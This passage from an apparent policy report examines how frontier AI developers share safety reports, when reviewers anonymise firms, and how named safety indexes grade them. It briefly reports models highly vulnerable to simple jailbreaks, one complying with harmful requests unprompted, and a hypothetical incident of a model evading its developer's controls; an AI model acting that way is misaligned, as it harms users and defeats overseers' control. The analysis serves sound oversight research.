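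That threat may not work. If five firms do nothing, the sixth can't reach the target alone, so it is also stable for nobody to contribute. Firms would also have to know roughly where the threshold lies. If they don't, a small cut in effort makes regulation only slightly more likely, and firms are again tempted to rely on each other's efforts. The threat also has to be credible. After a shortfall, officials might prefer to accept whatever sharing there is instead of spending years on a new law, and firms can foresee that.

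### What each firm could report without revealing content

All these remedies work inside the group or on the group as a whole, so the public learns nothing from them about any single firm. That requires someone to publish a separate record for each firm, though the records don't have to rank the firms. Holmstrom concluded that comparing team members is useful only for the information it reveals, and that competition has no value in itself.

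The Forum runs the system through which members exchange reports, so it could presumably count them. Four measures would reveal a good deal about a firm without disclosing any flaw or attack:

- **Reports submitted:** how many reports the firm sent to other members in a year, in each of the three categories.
- **Time to submission:** the median number of days between the firm confirming a problem and telling the others.
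- **Requests answered:** the share of other members' questions that the firm answered within a set time, such as two weeks.
- **Fixes made:** how many reports from others led the firm to change a model, a safeguard or a test, and how many of its own reports led others to do so.

The number of reports is the easiest of these measures to collect and the easiest to inflate. The Frontier Model Forum warns that badly designed schemes lead to over-sharing, which burdens members with "low-value noise". One firm might send forty reports, typically two months after confirming each problem, with only two leading to a fix elsewhere. Another might send six, typically within five days, with five leading to fixes. The first firm would rank higher on volume, but most security teams would prefer the second firm's reports.

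A low count of reports is also hard to interpret. A firm with no reports may have found nothing, not looked, or not shared what it found. A firm can answer requests and act on other firms' reports without finding new flaws, so those two measures would show whether a firm that reports nothing takes any part. The measure of time needs a strict definition of when a problem is "confirmed", because a firm that chooses that date itself can make any delay look short.

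For the attack on both Anthropic and Microsoft, these measures would record one useful report for each firm. Readers could see that both had contributed, and no one would have to decide how to divide the credit.

Members could reveal less by publishing the figures once a year and in ranges, such as "six to twenty reports". They have already discussed a similar compromise for tests of whether models could help with biological weapons. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its March 2025 brief on those tests sorted the information into what firms should publish, what only trusted experts should see and what should stay private. Members could likewise publish the count for each firm and keep the reports private.

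## Why do reviewers leave out firms' names, and can so few firms stay anonymous?

A firm might let the Frontier Model Forum publish a yearly count of reports but object to having its own name beside the number. Reviewers often accept such objections, and some of their reasons are good. But there are so few frontier developers that people who know the industry well may still be able to identify an unnamed firm.

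### The case for leaving names out

Reviewers' strongest reason for leaving out names is probably that they depend on developers for access. An outsider can't test an unreleased model, question a developer's staff or read its internal incident log unless the developer agrees. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, raised this problem in May 2024 about the UK's AI Safety Institute, whose testers could get access to models only with the companies' agreement. A reviewer has to weigh publishing a named result this year against the risk of having no results next year. Naming one firm tells readers a little more about it, but if two others withdraw in response, the next review can't tell readers anything about them.

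Reviewers may also get more candid answers if they leave out firms' names. Suppose a reviewer asks six developers how often in the past year they released a model before finishing a planned safety test, and for one of them the true answer is three times. The firm's lawyers will want to say as little as possible if the answer will be printed next to its name, but the firm loses little by admitting to three if the answer will only go into a total. The anonymous report could therefore be more accurate. This argument applies only to information a reviewer has to get from the firm itself. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies by name without needing their cooperation because they used published documents.

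Some information would also help an attacker. Wang and colleagues accept that if a firm is completely open about how it protects its model weights, it could undermine that protection. A table showing that a particular developer has no programme for catching disloyal staff would help anyone hoping to steal a model, whereas "five of sixteen firms have no programme" would not. Even so, for each of their three indicators on the security of weights, the reviewers found at least one company whose public documents earned the point. Anthropic, for instance, discloses that it has an insider risk programme. Firms can evidently publish a "yes" without much danger, but once a reviewer names every firm with a "yes", readers can work out which firms don't have one.

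Trade secrets are a weaker reason to leave out names. The California news outlet CalMatters (2025) reported that firms may redact what they call trade secrets from disclosures under SB 53, the state's new law on frontier AI, and that companies commonly use such redactions to avoid sharing information about their models. A trade secret concerns how a firm does something, and a reviewer can usually omit that and still name the firm. For example, a reviewer could report that Microsoft completed a test without revealing any methods a competitor could copy.

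### What competition law used to allow

Competition law is the most technical of the reasons. Rivals that exchange commercial information can use it to coordinate prices or plans, even without an explicit agreement. For nearly thirty years, American firms had some guidance on how to pool data safely. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had described a "safety zone" for exchanges in health care, and said that in general they would not challenge an exchange inside it. The law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth summarises the conditions:

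- A third party, such as a trade association, manages the exchange.
- The information is more than three months old.
- At least five participants provide the data behind each statistic.
- No participant's data makes up more than 25% of the statistic by weight.
- The statistics are aggregated enough that no participant can discern another's data.

Other industries came to rely on the same conditions. According to WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023), the FTC applied them generally in a 2014 public statement, and the Justice Department cited them in its guidance for human resources professionals.

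The Justice Department withdrew the guidance on 3 February 2023 (Venable, *DOJ Withdraws Past Guidance Including "Safety Zone" for Information Exchanges*, 2023), five months before four developers founded the Frontier Model Forum. Doha Mekki, a senior antitrust official, had explained the decision in a speech the day before the withdrawal. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges*, her three main objections were that exchanges run by a third party can harm competition at least as much as direct ones, that new algorithms and AI have made data more than three months old valuable for some products, and that having five participants does not make an exchange safe if together they hold a large share of the market.

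Mekki's last objection fits frontier AI well. The Forum's six members would have met the minimum of five firms, but they include several of the world's largest developers. JD Supra's *Senior DOJ Antitrust Official Announces Withdrawal of Information Exchange Guidelines* reports that Mekki said there were no plans to replace the guidance. She was speaking in 2023, so a forum that wanted to pool data now would need current legal advice.

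Losing the safety zone removed an assurance but did not make pooled exchanges illegal. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a firm to share less, or to share only heavily aggregated figures. This legal uncertainty is a fair reason for the Forum not to publish each member's release plans or unreleased capabilities. It applies less to a count of reports, which reveals little about prices or products. It hardly applies to reviewers who work from public documents, because every competitor can already read them.

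### Coded results from the UK

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published its first technical findings in May 2024 using code names for the models. It tested five publicly available language models, which it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. AISI said only that they came from "major labs". Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders knew neither the models' names nor whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

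The labels still allowed AISI to show how the models differed:

| Model | Chemistry and biology questions | Software tasks done without supervision | Resistance to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple | Similar to human experts | Completed 20–40% of short tasks and no long ones | Highly vulnerable to simple attacks |
| Blue | Similar to human experts | Completed 20–40% of short tasks and no long ones | Highly vulnerable to simple attacks |
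| Green | Marginally weaker than experts | Completed under 10% of short tasks; no test on long ones | Highly vulnerable; also complied with up to 28% of one set of harmful questions without any attack |
| Red | Similar to human experts | No result given | Highly vulnerable to simple attacks |
| Yellow | More partial answers than experts | No result given | No result given |

A pooled report would have lost most of this. The statement "Some models comply with harmful requests even without an attack" is true, but it doesn't show that Green stood out. The labels also help a careful reader correct the summary. AISI states in its highlights that "all tested LLMs" were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but the detailed results cover only four models and leave out Yellow. Even a reader who knew the five developers couldn't attribute that finding to all five.

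AISI gave each developer detailed findings on its own model, so each could work out which colour was its own, leaving four to assign. Part of AISI's test set was public, including 83 hacking puzzles for high-school students and a standard set of harmful requests, and AISI had released its evaluation software. A developer could therefore run the same puzzles on its competitors' models and look for matching scores. Models change and results vary from run to run, so the scores would not match exactly, but even a rough match might distinguish a model that solves most of the puzzles from one that solves few.

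AISI's reasons for withholding the names are less clear. It didn't need special permission to use models already on the market. But it also wanted access to unreleased models, and weeks earlier, three of the four developers that had promised such access reportedly still hadn't provided it. The institute may not have wanted to embarrass the developers.

By spring 2026, AISI (now the AI Security Institute) had begun publishing evaluations that named the model and its developer. It reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks. So naming a firm doesn't always end cooperation. This is limited evidence, though, because a strong result on hacking tasks partly serves to advertise the model. A report naming a developer that had broken a promise would be a harder test of whether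 the developer would keep cooperating.

### California's incident reports

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish "anonymized and aggregated information" each year about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Both developers and members of the public can report incidents. Although SB 53 is a law rather than a voluntary pledge, it will produce one of the few regular public reports on safety failures at several developers. CalMatters suggests the results may clarify how far AI can attack infrastructure or act without human direction, but readers won't learn which models were involved.

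The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of reports that agencies owe the legislature.

Journalists can't identify the firms through a public records request, because the legislature exempted the incident reports from California's public records law. It also exempted employees' reports and developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Large developers send summaries of those assessments to the office through a separate channel that the legislature made confidential. An earlier draft had a different publisher for the yearly summary, the Attorney General, but that summary would also have been anonymised and aggregated, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

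This arrangement favours candour, because a developer can describe what went wrong knowing that its account won't appear under its name. Whether firms stay anonymous will depend largely on how finely the office divides the numbers. If it reports only a total of twelve incidents, readers can't attribute any of them. If it reports eleven thefts of data and one case of a model evading its developer's controls, and a newspaper has already covered such a case, readers will probably connect the two. In a year with few incidents the total might be one, and the report would then be describing a single firm's incident without naming the firm.

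METR has a different reason to combine firms' results. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR announced a plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each developer, and to combine these findings into public assessments of whether the industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk.

### Two rules from official statistics

Government statisticians have long had to publish totals without exposing the businesses that contributed to them, and they commonly use two kinds of rule. Under a minimum-count rule, the office withholds a figure if it has fewer than a set number of contributors. Under a dominance rule, the office withholds a figure if one contributor, or a few together, account for more than a set share of it. The American safety zone had one rule of each kind, with a minimum of five contributors and a maximum share of 25%.

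The minimum count makes it harder to work out a firm's figure by subtraction. If two firms contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure and get the other's exactly. With three firms, two would have to share their figures to work out the third's, and with six, five would have to. The dominance rule covers totals that meet the minimum count but include one firm so large that the total nearly equals its figure.

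Suppose that the Forum's six members sent each other 100 reports in a year, and that the Forum published only the total. Whether that would be safe depends on how the 100 divide:

| Reports from each firm | Five or more contributors? | Largest share 25% or less? | Second-largest firm's upper limit for the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18, 17, 16, 15, 14 | Yes | Yes (20%) | 82 |
| 40, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5 | Yes | No (40%) | 80 |
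| 90, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | Yes | No (90%) | 97 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 0, 0 | No | Yes (25%) | 75 |

The second-largest firm gets the figure in the last column by subtracting its own reports from 100. In the first row this is useless, because the limit of 82 is four times the true figure of 20. In the third row, a firm with three reports knows that the others sent 97. If it also suspects that one competitor sent nearly all of them, it can estimate that competitor's figure at 97 and be wrong by only 8%.

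Six contributors exceed the minimum of five by only one, and that margin is easily lost. If two members publish their own figures, perhaps because the figures are good, anyone can subtract them from the total, and the remainder covers only four firms. Firms that want to stay anonymous therefore depend on the others not publishing their figures, and on every member having something to report. A total for one narrow category, such as reports on biological risks, may have only two or three contributors even though the Forum has six members.

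Neither rule works well for yes-or-no results. Each firm counts equally, so no firm dominates, but a firm that knows its own answer can still learn a lot about the others. For example, when three of four developers had not yet given AISI access, the one that had given it could tell that none of the others had.

The same reasoning is much weaker in a larger and more evenly divided group. Half of the sixteen White House signatories got no point for outside testing. If the reviewers had published only that count, the chance that some other particular firm was among the eight would have looked much the same to everyone:

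| Who is guessing | Three of four fell short | Eight of sixteen got no point |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 75% | 50% |
| A firm that fell short | 67% | 47% |
| A firm that did not | 100% | 53% |

These figures apply to a guesser who knows only which firms are in the group. In practice, competitors know much more.

### How averages give a firm away

A reader doesn't need inside knowledge if a reviewer publishes two averages for groups that differ by one firm. Wang and colleagues did this, harmlessly, since they also published every firm's score. They report an average of 69.0% for the seven companies that signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and 74.4% for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Those six are the July signatories without Inflection. So:

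7 × 69.0 = 483.0

6 × 74.4 = 446.4

483.0 − 446.4 = 36.6

The two averages imply that Inflection scored about 36.6%, and rounding could move that figure by at most 0.65 points either way. With thirty indicators, scores come in steps of 3.3 points, and the only possible score in that range is 11 out of 30, or 36.7%, which is what the reviewers gave Inflection. If they had withheld the individual scores to protect the firms, these two averages would still have revealed Inflection's.

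Subtraction is only as good as the numbers that go into it. The eight companies that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%, which makes a total of 356.8. The text of the paper prints scores for all eight. Suppose that Adobe's were missing and a reader tried to recover it from the other seven:

| | Score printed in the text | Score from the full table of indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere | 43.4% | 43.3% |
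| IBM | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Nvidia | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Palantir | 36.7% | 46.7% |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Scale AI | 36.7% | 40.0% |
| Stability AI | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Sum of the seven | 306.8 | 320.0 |
| Left over for Adobe | 50.0% | 36.8% |

Adobe appears to have scored 50.0% when its score is calculated by subtraction from the printed scores, but the text gives it 36.7%. The text is correct, because the reviewers' full table gives Adobe 11 points out of 30, which is 36.7%. The small difference from 36.8% comes from rounding. The 50.0% is wrong because the printed scores of two other companies contain errors, and the subtraction carried both errors into Adobe's result.

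Palantir accounts for most of the gap. The reviewers gave it a default score of three out of three for the security of model weights because, to their knowledge, it doesn't develop frontier models. Those three points are 10% of the thirty, which is exactly the difference between its two scores. The text also says that no company got full marks for that commitment, although the full table shows Palantir with 100%. The most likely explanation is that the reviewers awarded the default points late and didn't update every passage.

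Scale AI's score is still unsettled. It is 12 points in the full table but only 11 in the detailed notes on the company, which don't include the point for sharing information with other firms. The published average of 44.6% requires a score of 12, since 11 would give 44.2%.

Readers could find these mistakes because the reviewers published all 480 individual scores. In an anonymous review, someone who did the same subtraction would have gotten a precise but wrong figure for Adobe, and Adobe couldn't have corrected it without revealing its own score.

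A single firm usually can't work out another firm's score from a group total alone. IBM could subtract its 53.3% from the September group's total and learn that the other seven averaged about 43%, but this doesn't reveal how Cohere did. Someone would need the scores of seven firms to work out the eighth. In a group of three or four, they would need only two or three scores, which are much easier to find.

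### How details give a label away

Another weakness of coded results is that the details that make them useful can also identify the firm. If Wang and colleagues had replaced the sixteen White House signatories' names with numbers but kept a column for the date of signing, readers could still have identified Apple, the only firm that signed in July 2024, and seen that it had the lowest score in the group.

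Descriptions of a model can identify its developer in the same way. If a coded table showed that a company's flagship model only generates images, readers could narrow the sixteen signatories to two, Adobe and Stability AI. If it also showed that anyone can download the model's weights, only Stability AI would remain.

Release dates are perhaps the most revealing detail, since developers publicize their releases as much as they can. Readers could easily identify the developer from a report that "Model C", released in the second week of a given month, failed a safety test. Reviewers can give only the year, but then readers can't tell whether the tested version is still in use or two generations old. The same trade-off applies to a model's size, its price, whether it handles audio and which countries it is sold in.

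Even missing results can be a clue to a model's identity. AISI wrote that it focused on the most capable models for some problems, and its results for unsupervised software tasks cover only Purple, Green and Blue. A reader might reasonably guess that AISI considered Red and Yellow less capable.

### Who is left guessing

All these methods work best for people who already know a lot. In AISI's exercise, the institute knew all five names and each developer could identify its own model. Competitors had the staff and computing power to rerun the public tests. Customers, journalists and most legislators had only five colour labels to start with and no list of candidates.

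A hospital choosing a chatbot in the summer of 2024 could have read that one leading model complied with more than a quarter of a set of harmful questions when simply asked, but it couldn't have known which model to avoid. A rival developer that had worked out which model was Green could have told the hospital in a sales meeting, but the hospital couldn't have checked the claim.

Trade secrets and competition law are reasons to keep information from rivals, but in a group of five or six firms, rivals are the readers most likely to work out which firm is which. If a fact would help them, omitting it is safer than omitting only the firm's name.

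Getting access and candid answers is a stronger reason to leave out names. A firm that talks to reviewers mostly fears public embarrassment, and an anonymous label protects it because the public usually can't work out which firm it refers to. The label is justified when the firm would otherwise have told the reviewer nothing, but it is hard to justify for anything the reviewer could have found on the firm's own website.

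## How reliable are the reviews that grade each firm by name?

A reviewer who prints a company's name beside its grade spares readers the guesswork of matching labels to firms. But readers still need to know what the grade measures, since a company can keep every promise it made and do badly by someone else's idea of safety. Three recent reviews grade developers on quite different things:

- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives nine companies letter grades for safety in general.
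- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, score the text of twelve safety frameworks.
- Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, score how much thirteen companies disclose about their main models.

### How a reviewer arrives at a grade

To grade a firm, a reviewer has to choose criteria, collect evidence, score it, weigh the scores and decide whether to let the firm reply. For example, one of the 65 criteria Stelling and colleagues use is whether a company's framework states a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk the company is willing to accept. All 65 come from a proposal that adapts practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI.

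The researchers use only the framework as evidence. They ignore research papers and model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and limits), partly because large firms publish more of them. OpenAI's framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This defines how bad the harm would be, but the researchers also want to know how high a probability of such harm the company would accept.

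They then score the criterion from 0% to 100%, where 25% means the framework partially addresses it. All twelve companies scored below 25% for setting a risk tolerance. The researchers weight each criterion by how much they think it matters, then combine the criteria into four dimensions that count equally. Anthropic got 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance, which average to 34%.

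Stelling and colleagues describe no stage at which companies could contest their scores. Wan and colleagues sent every company its initial scores and gave it a week to respond. On average, the companies corrected or added to what they had disclosed on about 19 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points, a large increase given that the final average was only 40.7.

| Step | Future of Life Institute | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
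|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 37 indicators in six domains | 65 criteria in four dimensions | 100 indicators in three domains |
| Evidence | Public material and a survey of the firms | Safety frameworks only | Public material and reports that seven firms wrote for the index |
| Scoring | Letter grade for each domain | 0–100% for each criterion | Yes or no for each indicator |
| Weights | Reviewers' choice within domains; domains equal | Set by the researchers; dimensions equal | One point for each indicator |
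| Firm's say | Survey before grading | None described | Reply to first scores |

Wan and colleagues also provide the best evidence on how often two scorers agree. Two members of their team scored all 1,300 results separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. They settled the rest, about eleven per company, by discussion. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion and two others check the results, and they published their reasons for all 780 scores. The Future of Life Institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

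### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute sent the companies a 35-question survey in April, stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and published its grades in July. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI among the Seoul signatories) answered the survey, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every domain. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores. The scale runs from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F.

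| Firm | Overall | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Current harms (9) | Safety frameworks (4) | Existential safety (4) | Governance (4) | Information sharing (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
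| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities. "Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, watermarks, privacy, incidents and military use.

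Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, Meta has risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI has fallen from fourth to seventh. These changes in rank are similar in size, but xAI's score changed more than twice as much as Meta's. Meta gained 0.22 points, which was enough to lift it two places because only 0.15 points separated fourth place from seventh in winter. xAI lost 0.52 points, nearly half its score.

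The letter grades can also be misleading. They seem to be always rounded down, so OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. (One passage in the Institute's text gives OpenAI a C+.) If the Institute had rounded to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and Mistral would be the only company to fail. The headline result of three failing firms, one each from the United States, China and Europe, therefore depends partly on the rounding.

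The graders' views also matter. Axios noted that the Institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-source developers, whose customers can build in their own safety controls. This is a fair objection to some of the indicators, but Mistral could release its models openly and still publish a safety framework.

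### Do the grades measure promises kept?

The reviews that grade each firm by name are mostly unreliable. The Seoul commitments are one of the Institute's 37 indicators. They belong to the Information Sharing domain, alongside indicators for answering the Institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. If every indicator in the domain counted equally, the Seoul commitments would make up a sixtieth of a company's overall score. Part of the evidence also comes from the firms themselves. The grading sheet records that Anthropic has "substantially implemented" its framework, based on Anthropic's survey response.

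Other indicators, including outside testing, watermarks and rewards for finding flaws, cover subjects on which firms made promises. But the Institute asked its reviewers to grade performance against absolute standards, and a company's promises don't set those standards. The grades for safety frameworks show what readers can miss as a result:

| Firm | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Published a safety framework? | Grade for safety frameworks |
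|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- |

Mistral and Z.ai broke a promise to publish a framework. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never made that promise, although they and Z.ai signed a less specific set of Chinese commitments. A reader can't tell any of this from the grades.

The Institute's reviewers come closer to assessing promises in their comments on the four companies that they found had weakened earlier commitments to pause:

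- Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.
- OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors.
- Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta also retreated from its pause commitments, though the reviewers' summary gives no details.

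At least one of these changes came before 2026, since the OpenAI framework that the reviewers criticised dates from April 2025. A firm could also weaken a commitment without getting a lower grade. Anthropic did so between the winter and summer editions, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, but a detailed framework can still commit a firm to less than the previous version did.

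The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, tried to check promises more directly with its Seoul Commitment Tracker. In February 2025 it graded the sixteen original signatories on whether they had met their deadline of 10 February. Ten, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly met every component of the commitment. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six firms got an F.

Even these grades mix compliance with quality. The Project counted six signatories that had met every component, but it gave none of them better than a B- and criticised all the companies' risk thresholds as vague. "Not every component" also covers firms at different stages. On a list that METR kept at about that time, Meta had a framework, xAI had a draft and Mistral had nothing.

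The tracker's grades are now mostly out of date. Meta has since revised its framework more than once, while Mistral still had none in June 2026. xAI published a final version of its framework in August 2025, but Stelling and colleagues report that it dropped specific capability thresholds that were in the draft. They also report that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. A reviewer who only checked whether xAI had a finished framework would have recorded an improvement.

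Stelling and colleagues don't score compliance. They cover only firms that had already published a framework, and they judge its text by the standards of other high-risk industries. Wan and colleagues measure how much firms disclose, whether or not the firms promised to disclose it. Of these reviews, only Wang and colleagues' scores on the White House commitments are based on the wording of firms' promises.

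### How the reviews rank the same firms

Five developers appear in all three of the newer reviews. This is their order if the other companies are left out:

| Firm | Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.66) | 1st (34%) | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.28) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd |
| Google | 3rd (2.01) | 4th (20%) | 2nd |
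| Meta | 4th (1.32) | 3rd (21%) | 4th |
| xAI | 5th (0.65) | 5th (16%) | 5th |

The reviewers' agreement on the top and bottom firms is impressive given how differently they work, but they are not fully independent. The Institute takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the non-profit behind Stelling and colleagues' study. SaferAI also shared its underlying evidence with the Institute, so a mistake in that evidence could affect both reviews.

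This overlap also shows how much the results depend on who does the grading. In December 2025, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute were judging safety frameworks under the same four headings. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. The Institute's winter *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that its panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+.

Stelling and colleagues say they reward definite commitments. Meta is more explicit about how its models could cause harm and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The Institute's reviewers were free to give more weight to other features. The one-point lead is also tiny. With 65 criteria, raising a typical one from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the total, so judging two or three criteria differently could reverse the order.

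Reviews that cover more than frameworks tend to favour Google. AI Lab Watch, researcher Zach Stein-Perlman's project, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the other evidence these reviews include, such as safety research and model cards.

IBM is the most extreme case. Wan and colleagues gave it 95 out of 100, the highest score in the history of their index, but it got only 53% on the White House commitments. It isn't in the other two reviews, and it has never published a full safety framework. The 95 reflects disclosures such as where IBM got its training data and what one of its models cost to build (about $10 million), so a reader who took it as a grade for managing severe risks would be badly misled. It may also be easier to be open about a model of that size than about one at the frontier.

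### Four objections to named grades

#### Silence counts as failure

Firms can do more than they publish. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because companies rarely disclose this information. Some of its reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there.

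Stelling and colleagues reply that they score only what a company ought to publish, since the purpose of a framework is to let outsiders hold the company to it. This argument is persuasive for the Seoul signatories, which promised to be transparent, but less so for DeepSeek, which didn't sign.

Asking the firms is a better remedy. Wang and colleagues found that eleven of the sixteen White House signatories had published nothing on the security of model weights by the end of 2024. A year later, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their thirteen companies disclosed such measures, partly, they say, because firms made disclosures for their index. The two groups of companies differ, but some firms in the earlier review probably scored zero because they hadn't disclosed their security measures, not because their security was bad.

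#### Disclosure counts for more than conduct

A review based only on companies' documents scores the quality of those documents, whether or not the companies follow them. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising in its framework to share its test results. They take frameworks at face value, so this didn't reduce xAI's score. A company could also earn marks for setting a danger threshold, even if the threshold was far too high.

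The Institute's grades rest partly on how AI systems behave in practice, because its Current Harms domain includes benchmark results and real incidents. xAI got an F in that domain after reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors. But most of the Institute's other evidence consists of documents.

Disclosure doesn't always help a company. OpenAI was the only firm to tell the Institute how its outside tests relate to its internal use of a model. It said that outsiders finished testing only after a period of broad use inside the company, and the Institute listed this as a weakness in its report. OpenAI also admitted in the survey that no written policy requires it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. It still led the risk assessment domain, so candour evidently didn't ruin its grade, but a rival could reasonably conclude that it is safer to leave such questions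 blank.

#### The weights are arbitrary

There is no agreed way to decide whether governance matters more than testing. In Stelling and colleagues' review, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall. It leads by 14 points on governance and 3 on treating risks, but trails by 6 and 7 on the other two dimensions. Governance counts for 25% of the total. If it counted for less than about 19%, and the other three dimensions shared the rest equally, OpenAI would come first.

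Giving every indicator one point doesn't avoid the problem. In Wan and colleagues' index, disclosing how much water a company used to train its model counts as much as disclosing when it would consider a model too risky to release.

The usual check is to change the weights and see which results stay the same. In the Institute's index, Anthropic leads five of the six domains, so it would stay first under almost any weighting. The lower ranks depend more on the weights. Without the Current Harms domain, xAI would be roughly level with Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud instead of clearly behind them. Readers can run this check across domains but not within one, because the Institute didn't fix the weights within domains and doesn't publish each reviewer's grades.

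#### Firms write to the rubric

Once a reviewer publishes its criteria, a company can add sentences to its framework that meet them without changing anything else. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42, a developer based in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework. G42 then came third of twelve in SaferAI's review, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

This doesn't prove favouritism. G42 may have taken good advice, and it still scored only 24%. If the criteria describe good practice, a company that adopts them has made clearer promises, which is part of what a reviewer wants. But none of these scores shows whether G42 follows its framework.

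Changing the questions between editions makes it harder for firms to tailor what they write to the rubric. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of their 100 indicators unchanged from the 2024 edition. The Institute carried over 35 of its indicators and added two, which makes its editions easier to compare but easier for firms to prepare for.

### Does grading change what firms do?

The Institute's index has now run to four editions. Seven companies appear in each of the last three, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for that summer:

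| Firm | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 1.40 | 1.64 | 1.47 |

The average score rose by 0.24 and then lost most of the gain. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in about six months, then fell most of the way back. It seems unlikely that the company's conduct changed that much twice in a year. A change in the evidence, or in how the reviewers read it, may explain much of the swing.

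The evidence on xAI changed because the company answered the winter survey but not the summer one. Its grades dropped from D to F for governance and from C to D for information sharing, two domains that draw on survey answers. The company may have become less safe, less communicative or both. The two new indicators on incidents and military use can't explain much of the fall in its overall score. They fall under current harms, where xAI already had an F, and that domain could have lowered the overall score by at most 0.12.

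Single indicators are often more informative than totals. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy, and a year later Anthropic had done so too. Grading may have prompted the change, but so may legislators, who were adding whistleblower protections to AI laws at about the same time. Results worsened on another indicator, trials with human participants on biological risks. Only Anthropic had run such trials in the summer 2025 edition, and by summer 2026 no company had run them on the model that the Institute assessed, though Anthropic could have run them on a different model.

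The best evidence that grading changes anything is about disclosure and comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In reports they wrote for the 2024 edition, companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators. They probably would not have published these particular facts in this form without the index.

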